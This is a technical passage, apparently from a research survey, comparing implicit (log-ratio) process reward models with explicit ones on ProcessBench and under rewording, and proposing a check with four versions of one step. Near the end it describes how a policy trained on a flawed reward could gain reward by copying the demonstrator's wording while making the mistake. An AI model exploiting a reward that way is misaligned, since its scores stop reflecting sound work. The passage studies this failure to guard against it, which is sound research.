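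The evidence for this is mixed. Using a model 13 times as large improves the endogenous reward by only 0.2 points, so a bigger model's likelihoods are not automatically better at exposing errors. The improvement appears only after training on answers, as the explanation predicts. But on the Llama models, the gap between IPVRM and the implicit PRM grows from 6.1 points with one billion parameters to 8.3 with three billion. The three-billion model still solves few of the problems, so it may be too weak to show the effect. Gao and colleagues also trained only a small set of added weights on Qwen3-8B, but all the weights of the other models, which may have left the largest model less dependent on the tagged format.

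### Scoring one step or everything so far

The implicit PRM can score a step in two ways. Whole-prefix scoring sums the log-ratios over the prefix, meaning every token from the start of the solution to the end of the step, and treats the sum as the log-odds that the solution is still on track. Step-only scoring sums only the log-ratios within the step.

Suppose three steps score 1.0, 0.8 and −1.5 and the cut-off is zero. Step-only scoring flags the third step. Whole-prefix scoring uses the running totals, which are 1.0, 1.8 and 0.3, so it passes the solution because the first two scores outweigh the third.

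On Qwen3-0.6B, step-only scoring was better for all three trained log-ratios:

| Scoring method | Whole-prefix F1 | Step-only F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit PRM | 23.8 | 25.4 |
| DPO loss | 23.2 | 27.8 |
| IPVRM | 32.1 | 39.1 |

The table of results in both formats uses step-only scores. The choice of reading matters most for IPVRM, although its training targets whole prefixes.

### Supervising every prefix

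IPVRM stands for Implicit Prefix-Value Reward Model. It keeps the log-ratio but gives every prefix its own training target. The score of the prefix that ends at token t is:

prefix score = (β / t) × sum of the log-ratios of tokens 1 to t

Dividing by t makes prefixes of different lengths comparable, since the sum tends to grow in size as tokens accumulate. The label of each prefix is the final outcome of the solution it came from. With σ as the function that turns log-odds into a probability, the loss for a prefix is:

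- −log σ(prefix score − m) if the solution ended right
- −log σ(−prefix score − m) if it ended wrong

The margin m pushes the two groups apart. After training, the score of a step or token is the undivided sum up to and including it, minus the undivided sum just before it.

Every prefix of a failed solution gets the label "failed", including the sound prefixes before the mistake. In the example with "65", this favours model B, whose running total matches the label by being negative from the first token, whereas A's stays positive until the last one. Other solutions correct for this. If half of the solutions that start with "12" end right, that prefix gets the label "right" half of the time, and its score settles between the two. Each label is a single noisy sample of the chance of success from that point, and the network averages over similar prefixes. This requires enough similar prefixes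 with both outcomes, but every token now supplies a comparison, not only the end of the solution.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the score is not an actual probability, because training uses a margin and selects equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. They treat it as a way to separate promising prefixes from unpromising ones. Removing the margin lowered F1 on Qwen3-0.6B from 39.1 to 37.0 and best-of-N accuracy from 28.1% to 26.1%.

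The margin also conflicts with the limit on the scores of right solutions. With β = 10 and m = 5, a right prefix meets its target only if its average log-ratio per token is above 0.5. No scoring model can reach that average across the right solutions that the reference model writes, unless the reference almost never solves the problem. Over 500 tokens, an average of 0.5 adds up to 250, while the limit for a problem with a 50% success rate is 0.69. Most of the separation between right and wrong prefixes must therefore come from lowering the scores of wrong ones. Consistent with this, the average log-ratio per token was negative for all four models in the later reinforcement learning runs.

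Gao and colleagues don't consider the log-ratio unsuitable in itself. They attribute the fault to what it learns to represent, and IPVRM's results support them, since it uses the same kind of ratio as the implicit PRM and matches Q-RM. They describe the repair as aligning training with use, but the alignment is incomplete. With a cut-off at zero, whole-prefix scoring uses exactly the quantity that IPVRM learned, because dividing by length doesn't change a score's sign, yet it scores 7 points lower than using the differences.

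### Choosing a solution and finding an error

Gao and colleagues also tried giving more weight to late prefixes in one version of IPVRM's loss and to early prefixes in another.

| Prefixes with most weight | Best-of-N, Qwen3-0.6B (%) | ProcessBench F1, Qwen3-0.6B | Best-of-N, Llama-3.2-1B (%) | ProcessBench F1, Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late | 46.5 | 37.2 | 15.3 | 32.4 |
| All equal | 45.2 | 39.1 | 14.3 | 34.0 |
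| Early | 43.1 | 40.1 | 14.2 | 35.3 |

Best-of-N accuracy here is measured only on MATH-500. On both models, opposite weightings work best for best-of-N selection and for finding the first error in ProcessBench. Choosing a finished solution mainly requires judging its end, where the answer is, while finding the first error requires judging early prefixes well, since many errors in ProcessBench come early.

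Jia and colleagues found that an implicit PRM was better at finding errors but worse at selecting answers than a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's step labels. They trained both on the Math-Shepherd dataset, starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. The implicit PRM scored 32.5 on ProcessBench, against 27.8 for the PRM with step labels. In best-of-N selection on MATH-500, the implicit PRM averaged 49.6%, slightly below a plain majority vote at 50.2%, while the PRM with step labels averaged 53.8%. The implicit PRM was the better selector in the experiments of Yuan and colleagues, so how it compares with Math-Shepherd depends on the data and the base model as well as on the test.

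Results for other PRMs show that best-of-N accuracy can reveal little about whether a PRM finds the faulty step. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* used several PRMs to choose among eight solutions per problem from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on three benchmarks. The table compares the average accuracy of the chosen solutions with the F1 scores that Zheng and colleagues measured for the same PRMs.

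| PRM | Best-of-8 accuracy (%) | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | 60.0 | 26.6 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 60.4 | 31.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 60.8 | 42.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 60.4 | 56.5 |

F1 more than doubles from the first row to the last, while accuracy changes by less than one point. Two implicit PRMs reached 60.0% and 60.1%. A perfect selector would have reached 69.1%, so there was room for improvement.

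*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* concludes that a PRM can be useful without locating errors perfectly, which is fair for reranking. But then good reranking, the main evidence in the original case for the implicit PRM, is no evidence that the score finds the faulty step.

### Scoring tokens that the policy did not write

A log-ratio can score every token in the vocabulary at once, because each language model computes all next-token probabilities in a single pass. Gao and colleagues use this in distribution-level reinforcement learning (DistRL). Ordinary training updates only the tokens the policy wrote, but DistRL also updates the other likely candidates at each position, based on how each would change IPVRM's running total.

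The candidates are the tokens to which the policy gives a probability of at least 0.1. A sampled token still receives the usual update, based on the answer check and the accumulated prefix differences. The candidate update has a weight of 0.1 relative to the usual update, and its reference is the policy that generated the current batch.

With that reference, the candidate update resembles on-policy distillation. If it covered the whole vocabulary, its first step would move the policy directly towards the scoring model's probabilities, so the policy would pick up any habit of the scoring model. The threshold limits this by excluding text the policy would almost never write. It also leaves few alternatives, since the average position has only 1.33 candidates.

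The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks. The first column of results is GRPO with the answer check alone.

| Base model | Answer check only | GRPO with IPVRM | DistRL with IPVRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 14.5 | 16.3 | 16.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.5 | 36.3 | 37.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4.2 | 4.7 | 4.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.8 | 9.9 | 10.3 |

The combination did best on all four models and also beat PRIME on each. Gao and colleagues say that DistRL brings limited gains with unreliable rewards and consistent gains with IPVRM. Their ablation doesn't quite fit this. On Qwen3-0.6B, switching from GRPO to DistRL added 1.4 points with the implicit PRM, which was the worst at finding errors, but 0.1 with the DPO loss and 0.4 with IPVRM. IPVRM still gave the best final accuracy.

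Better prefix scores also account for less of the improvement than the headline comparison suggests. With DistRL on Qwen3-0.6B, replacing the implicit PRM with IPVRM raised accuracy from 14.7% to 15.4%, and adjusting the online updates for each problem's difficulty then raised it to 16.7%. The adjustment shifts the dividing line between right and wrong by the problem's success rate and gives more weight to the rarer outcome.

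The 0.02 correlation comes from this system. On the same 2,500 branches, the accumulated prefix value did better, with an area under the curve of 0.64, where 0.5 is chance. The branches came from 500 problems, so part of this result may come from telling hard problems from easy ones rather than from judging the latest token. Gao and colleagues accept that a token's one-step difference does not estimate long-term success, and call it a local signal that steers the policy towards what the scoring model rates highly. During training, DistRL raised the scoring model's rewards more clearly than the share of right answers, which improved by 0.2 to 0.5 points over GRPO.

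### A chance of success is not a verdict on a step

Even a perfect prefix value would have the same limit as the ideal score, because it would measure the chance of reaching the right answer, not whether the steps are valid. In ProcessBench, 3.5% of the solutions with right answers contain a wrong step on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. The solutions come from 2024 models, and stronger models make fewer such errors, but for those 2024 models an answer label was a poor guide to whether the reasoning was valid on olympiad problems.

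These shares allow a rough estimate of how much the mismatch lowers F1. A scoring model that missed the fault in every solution with a right answer, but made no other mistakes, would have an F1 of 98 on GSM8K, 91 on MATH, 86 on OlympiadBench and 79 on Omni-MATH, averaging 89. Real value models would also flag valid steps that lead into difficulties, so the estimate is generous. Still, it is so far above the scores of 25 to 46 in Gao and colleagues' experiments that the difference between success and validity can't be the main obstacle yet.

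Jia and colleagues try to bring the training target closer to validity. They argue that, of the two existing approaches, adding up step scores gives every step equal responsibility for the outcome, and estimating the chance of success makes a step's score depend on what comes after it. They start instead from the rule that a solution is only as good as its weakest step.

Their model estimates, for every prefix, the probability that it already contains an error. The estimate for the whole solution is an average of these probabilities that gives the highest ones the most weight. Taking only the maximum would follow the rule exactly, but the model then learned to make meaningful predictions only at the last prefix, which was enough to predict the label. With the average, every prefix contributes to the estimate.

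When trained on final answers alone, this method scored 40.2 on ProcessBench with the seven-billion-parameter model, while the implicit PRM scored 32.5. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the scores were 37.6 and 30.9. Jia and colleagues chose the setting that controls the weights by its score on ProcessBench's MATH problems, which favours their method on that subset, but the method also leads on average over the other three. It uses a separate output layer instead of a log-ratio, so the comparison doesn't show whether the weakest-link rule would improve a log-ratio reward.

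A further experiment separates the effect of label quality from the effect of lacking step labels. Jia and colleagues took PRM800K, a set of solutions with human-labeled steps, and reduced the labels to one per solution, indicating whether it contained any error. With Qwen3-4B, their method came close to a model trained on all the step labels. A single label per solution can therefore be enough to locate errors, if it describes the reasoning and not the answer. This result comes from the setting that scored best of several on ProcessBench itself, so it may somewhat overstate how close the method came.

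PRMs trained on answer labels have so far been worse at finding the faulty step than PRMs trained on step labels. Zheng and colleagues trained a PRM from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on the step labels of PRM800K, and it scored 56.5 on ProcessBench. Jia and colleagues started from the same model but used answer labels and different training solutions, and their PRM scored 40.2. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) also reports that step annotations are particularly important on ProcessBench, where a PRM trained on pseudo-labels scored very low.

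### ProcessBench in late 2026

The strongest PRMs on ProcessBench now write an analysis of each step before judging it. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reports an average F1 of 75.8 for its 14-billion-parameter model and 74.3 for its 4-billion-parameter one. GenPRM, an earlier model of this type with seven billion parameters, also scores 74.3. The best log-ratio in the experiments of Gao and colleagues reached 45.6 with eight billion parameters.

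The comparison favours the models that write analyses, since GPRM was trained on a stronger model's analyses and on examples from PRM800K. Its input for each step also includes the earlier steps, its verdicts on them, and the later steps. Including the later steps cut the share of cases in which it picked the wrong location from 37.6% to 15.7%, largely because it no longer marked exploratory detours as errors. A log-ratio can't use later steps, because a token's probability depends only on the text before it.

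Next-token probabilities can find errors better when they score a verdict on the step instead of the step itself. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* places a plus or minus sign after each step and measures the probability a language model assigns to the sign. It then trains a PRM to match the most plausible sign placements across many solutions. Trained without step or answer labels, the PRM averages about 48 on ProcessBench.

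The highest score that Zhang and colleagues list is still 87.9, which Zheng and colleagues measured in 2024 by asking o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, to find the first error. The list includes no proprietary model released since, so a current one would probably score higher.

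## Does the score survive rewording?

ProcessBench differs from an implicit PRM's training text in several ways at once, because the problems, the writers and the layout all change. A more direct way to find out whether a log-ratio responds to what a text means or to the words in it is to keep the meaning and change only the wording. Noam Razin, Yong Lin and colleagues ran tests of this kind in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*

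The experiment compares the log-ratio with an explicit reward model. Both start from the same language model, learn from the same pairs of preferred and rejected responses, and use the same loss as DPO. They differ only in where the score comes from. The explicit model has an extra output layer, called a linear head, that computes a score from the network's hidden representation of the whole response, a list of numbers that summarizes the text. The log-ratio needs no extra layer.

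Accuracy in these tests is the share of new pairs in which the preferred response scores higher, counting ties as half. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) had already reported that the log-ratio learned by DPO consistently did worse than an explicit reward model, using models of two to seven billion parameters.

### Checking an answer without being able to write it

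One proposed explanation for this gap is that raising a response's score means raising its probability, so the scoring model seems to need to learn to write correct responses as well as recognize them. In many tasks, writing them is much harder than recognizing them.

Razin and colleagues prove that the log-ratio can rank every correct response above every incorrect one even when the new model is barely more likely than the reference model to write a correct response. Suppose we multiply the reference model's probability of every correct response by 1.1, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. Every correct response now has a higher log-ratio than every incorrect one. But if the reference model writes a correct response once in a million attempts, the new model does so at most 1.1 times in a million.

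They also tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point exactly once and return to the start. Checking a route is easy, but no known method finds one quickly in every large network. Each prompt listed the points and links of a ten-point network, and each response gave the points in some order. The models, with one billion parameters, trained on 1,000 pairs of one valid and one invalid route. On 200 new pairs, the log-ratio was right 99.3% of the time and the explicit model 98.0%. The log-ratio's scoring model also generated a route for each training and test network, and none were valid.

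The need to generate correct responses therefore doesn't explain the gap. The result also agrees with Yuan and colleagues' finding that their best implicit PRM solved fewer problems than the model it started from.

The test is also an encouraging sign that a log-ratio can learn more than which tokens appear. Both routes in a pair contain the same ten numbers, so to tell them apart the scoring model had to relate each point to the one before it and to the list of links. But because the numbers are the same, the test doesn't measure how sensitive the score is to wording.

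### Why a rewording can lose what the original gains

Razin and colleagues attribute the gap to how a training update on one response affects other responses. Their analysis assumes that training changes only the network's last layer and leaves the hidden representations fixed.

An update to an explicit model raises a new response's score if that response's hidden representation is more like the preferred response's than the rejected one's. These representations largely reflect meaning, so the score of a paraphrase of the preferred response usually rises too.

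For a log-ratio, the update compares every token of the new response with every token of the training response. Each comparison contributes the similarity of the two contexts (the texts before the tokens) multiplied by a coefficient:

coefficient = [1 if the tokens are the same, otherwise 0] − P(new token | training context) − P(training token | new context) + sum over the vocabulary of the product of the two contexts' probabilities

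The coefficient is never negative when the tokens match, but it can be negative when they differ. Suppose a preferred solution continues with "so", and in both contexts the model gives "so" and "hence" a probability of 0.4 each, with the rest spread over many other words. The coefficients are 0.52 for "so", −0.48 for "hence" and about −0.08 for a word the model would almost never write there.

Training lowers the logit of each competing token in proportion to its current probability, and the most probable alternatives are often other ways of saying the same thing. If "hence" is six times as probable as an unsuitable word, the update lowers the logit of "hence" six times as much.

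In preference training, the rejected response contributes the same terms with the opposite sign, which can offset some of these losses. SFT has no rejected response to provide this offset, so a scoring model tuned only on demonstrations should be at least as prone to this effect, although the paper did not test one.

### The one-token theorem

In a simplified setting, Razin and colleagues prove that the log-ratio learns nothing about unseen wording. Their theorem assumes that:

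- the hidden representations stay fixed,
- every training response is a single token,
- both kinds of model are able to rank all the training pairs correctly, and
- training uses gradient descent with a small enough step, starting from the reference model.

Suppose the preferred answer to a question is "yes", with a probability of 0.4, and the rejected answer is "no", with a probability of 0.1. A small update changes the tokens' log-probabilities in the proportions +0.7 for "yes", −1.3 for "no" and −0.3 for every other token, including "sure" and "never", which did not appear in training. Because "sure" and "never" always change by the same amount, their log-ratios stay equal and don't show which word resembles "yes".

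The theorem extends this to all pairs of unseen tokens. The log-ratio's accuracy on them is exactly 50% throughout training, however well the hidden representations capture meaning. The explicit model eventually ranks correctly every pair that the best separating boundary between the training representations does, but this guarantees little if those representations are poorly organized.

Real solutions are less extreme, since most words in a paraphrase will have appeared in the training data. The theorem also concerns new responses, not new prompts. Razin and colleagues cite a proof by Im and Li that, under similar conditions, a log-ratio can generalize well to new prompts if it was trained on the responses.

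### Agreeing in other words

A small experiment tested the same idea with complete sentences. The prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The preferred answers all agreed, such as "In my view, the answer is yes", and the rejected ones all disagreed, such as "My judgement: never". Training used 80 prompts and four hand-written answers of each kind. The test used new answers with the same meanings, such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope".

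Both kinds of model ranked the original answers perfectly. On the new answers, the explicit model was still always right, while the log-ratio was right 2.2% of the time on the training prompts and 1.9% on new prompts. These are averages over four models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Changing the learning rate or β made little difference.

An accuracy of 2% is far worse than guessing, so the log-ratio had reversed the preference. The wording of the answers probably explains much of this. Both new agreeing answers begin with "My", as do half of the rejected answers in training and none of the preferred ones. Training would have made "My" an unlikely opening, so the new agreeing answers lose points on their first token. The experiment shows that overlapping tokens can outweigh meaning, but it doesn't give a good estimate of how much harm an ordinary rewording does.

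### Chat, mathematics and code

Larger experiments used six instruction-tuned models with one to eight billion parameters and three training runs for each setting. The models learned from 2,000 pairs of chat responses in one setting and 1,000 pairs of mathematics solutions from the RewardMATH dataset in the other. GPT-4.1 paraphrased the chat test responses and translated them into French and Spanish. The mathematics and code tests also used RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models.

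| Training data | Test data | Explicit model (%) | Log-ratio (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New chat responses | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| Chat | The same responses, paraphrased | 68.7 | 57.9 |
| Chat | The same responses in French | 64.5 | 61.6 |
| Chat | The same responses in Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 |
| Chat | Mathematics (RewardBench) | 51.3 | 73.7 |
| Chat | Mathematics (RewardMATH) | 59.4 | 59.3 |
| Chat | Code | 75.4 | 83.0 |
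| Mathematics | New RewardMATH solutions | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics (RewardBench) | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Mathematics | Chat | 48.7 | 47.5 |
| Mathematics | Code | 60.4 | 74.0 |

After training on chat, the explicit model averaged 66.5% on the three reworded sets and the log-ratio averaged 60.2%. When the subject changed to mathematics or code, the log-ratio did better, with 72.0% against 62.1% for the explicit model. After training on mathematics, both were close to chance on average when the subject changed (50.5% for the explicit model and 51.7% for the log-ratio), although the log-ratio was much better on code. Razin and colleagues leave open why the log-ratio sometimes does better on a new subject.

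The chat results are weaker evidence of fragility than the averages suggest. Paraphrasing lowered the explicit model's score by 6.5 points and the log-ratio's by 6.7, so the gap between them hardly changed. Translation lowered the explicit model's score more than the log-ratio's. The log-ratio was already behind on the original responses. Razin and colleagues also attribute this initial gap to wording, since new chat responses express familiar kinds of content in words that the training pairs did not contain. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't separate it from other reasons why the log-ratio might learn less from 2,000 pairs.

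The mathematics result is much more striking, since the log-ratio's accuracy fell from 97.2% to 51.5% while the explicit model's stayed near 99%. However, RewardBench's mathematics pairs are different solutions from a different source, although Razin and colleagues treat them as a change of wording. Accuracies of 97% to 99% are also suspiciously high for models this small if they have to judge the mathematics. The preferred and rejected solutions may differ in some simpler way that is common to both datasets and that the explicit model detects. If so, the comparison would show that the explicit model recognizes this feature in new wording, but it would be little evidence of whether either model can check a proof.

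Razin and colleagues also ruled out two other causes of the gap, using an eight-billion-parameter model trained on chat. The gap remained when the explicit model averaged its hidden representations over all response tokens, and when the log-ratio left out the reference model. The endogenous reward also leaves out the reference model, and this result suggests that doing so is unlikely to remove the sensitivity to wording.

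Asking a model whether the response is correct did help. They trained a third kind of model to answer "Yes" or "No" to that question and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. After training on mathematics, it reached 91.8% on RewardBench's mathematics pairs. This score is also a next-token probability, but the token is always "Yes", however the response is worded.

Explicit reward models are also sensitive to small changes in the input. *reWordBench* (2025) tested leading models from the RewardBench ranking and found that such changes disrupted the scores of every model, even though they should have had no effect.

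### What carries over to the scores of single steps

Razin and colleagues scored only whole responses and left rewards for intermediate steps to later work. Their analysis also applies to single tokens, because their formula for the change in a response's log-ratio is a sum of the changes in its tokens' scores. Training on right and wrong answers instead of preference pairs alters the size of each update but not the coefficients. An implicit PRM should therefore also tend to give lower scores to a sound step in unfamiliar words, and the reduction should be in the scores of the tokens that differ.

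The accuracies don't carry over to Yuan and colleagues' model or to PRIME. Their training set is much larger and covers many more wordings than 1,000 or 2,000 pairs do, and PRIME's online updates keep the wording it scores close to the wording it was trained on. A preference between whole responses also doesn't show whether a few tokens or most of them determined the result.

The ProcessBench experiments of Gao and colleagues provide the closest evidence for steps. The explicit Q-RM beat the implicit PRM on the Qwen models and on Llama-3.2-3B (F1 of 37.7 against 30.0), but was slightly behind on Llama-3.2-1B (27.3 against 27.9). IPVRM, which is a log-ratio like the implicit PRM, beat Q-RM on both Llama models, so a better training target can make up for much of the implicit PRM's weakness.

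Gao and colleagues also warn that unreliable token scores do more damage when training updates tokens that the policy did not write. When two expressions are interchangeable, both are likely to be among the candidates that DistRL updates, and the coefficient is most negative for these tokens.

### A check with four versions of one step

Anyone who plans to use a log-ratio reward can directly measure how sensitive it is to wording. They write a sound and a faulty version of the same solution step, each in both the demonstrator's wording and different wording. (For an implicit PRM, the demonstrator is whichever model wrote the training solutions.) The reward model then scores all four versions after the same preceding text.

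Suppose a shop cuts an $80 price by 25% and then raises the new price by 25%. The solution has correctly found that the price falls to $60, and the next step calculates the increase. The scores below are invented, and each is the sum of the log-ratios of the step's tokens.

| Version | Text of the step | Reward that passes | Reward that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, demonstrator's wording | The rise is 25% of 60, which is 15. | 1.2 | 2.4 |
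| Faulty, demonstrator's wording | The rise is 25% of 80, which is 20. | −1.9 | 1.5 |
| Sound, reworded | A quarter of 60 goes back on, so add 15. | 0.8 | −1.3 |
| Faulty, reworded | A quarter of 80 goes back on, so add 20. | −2.1 | −1.6 |

The effect of soundness is the sound version's score minus the faulty version's, averaged over the two wordings. The effect of wording is the score for the demonstrator's wording minus the score for the rewording, averaged over the sound and faulty versions.

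| Effect | Reward that passes | Reward that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness | (3.1 + 2.9) / 2 = 3.0 | (0.9 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.6 |
| Wording | (0.4 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.3 | (3.7 + 3.1) / 2 = 3.4 |

A reward passes the test for this step if both sound versions score higher than both faulty ones. The failing reward gives 1.5 to the faulty step in the demonstrator's wording and −1.3 to the sound step in different wording. A policy trained on it would gain 2.8 by adopting the demonstrator's wording and making the mistake.

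The failing reward still ranks the sound step above the faulty one within each wording, so it would pass a test that only edits a number in an existing solution, like the overtime-pay example. It could be useful for choosing among solutions that one model wrote in one format, because their wording varies little. In reinforcement learning, the reward must also work across wordings, since the policy can change its wording as well as its reasoning.

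The score can be split into a progress term and a habit term. Comparing a sound step with a faulty one in the same wording removes most of the habit term. Comparing two wordings of the same sound step mostly measures that term.

A few precautions make the result more reliable:

1. Use faults that the model can't find by matching numbers. Here the arithmetic in the faulty step is correct, and the wrong figure, 80, appears in the problem.
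2. Keep the versions about equally long, or the check will count an effect of length as an effect of wording.
3. Repeat the check on a hundred or more steps, with several kinds of fault, and report how often both sound versions beat both faulty ones. Scores in random order would pass one time in six.
4. If training keeps updating the scoring model, repeat the check during training.

Rewording can distort the result. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) measured how reward models respond to attributes such as sentiment by having a language model rewrite responses. The rewrites also changed other things. For example, GPT-4o corrected typos nearly every time, so the difference in score between an original and its rewrite included the effect of those corrections.

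Their remedy is to rewrite twice. For this check, a language model would reword the demonstrator's step, then rewrite the result in the demonstrator's style. The check would compare these two rewrites and leave out the original, so that both versions contain the rewriter's side effects. One can then insert the fault by changing the same numbers in each.

Reber and colleagues prove that rewriting twice gives an unbiased estimate of the attribute's effect on the reward if the side effects of rewriting don't depend on its direction and if their effect on the reward adds to the attribute's. The second condition is doubtful for a log-ratio, because every token's score depends on the words before it. Rewriting twice should therefore reduce the distortion but may not remove it.

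### What the check cannot show

A paraphrase rarely means exactly the same thing as the original. *reWordBench* states that its machine-written paraphrases are not strictly guaranteed to be equivalent. Razin and colleagues read 40 of their 400 paraphrases and accepted 39, and a second language model flagged 9 of the 400. In mathematics, a small change in meaning can make a sound step faulty, so a person should read the reworded steps before anyone trusts the scores.

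If rewording changes the score, the test also doesn't show why. The reference model might be more likely to make a mistake after an unfamiliar phrase, and part of the wording effect would then belong to the progress term. Sampling a few dozen continuations after each correct wording would test this, but a log-ratio reward is meant to avoid that sampling.

A reward can be stable under rewording and still miss logical faults. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, found that two explicit step scorers changed their scores by less than 0.1 for most reworded solutions but caught logical faults inconsistently, each missing kinds that the other detected. Even a reward that passes on many kinds of fault has been tested only on text that somebody thought to write, and a policy in training can move to phrasings that appear in none of the four versions.
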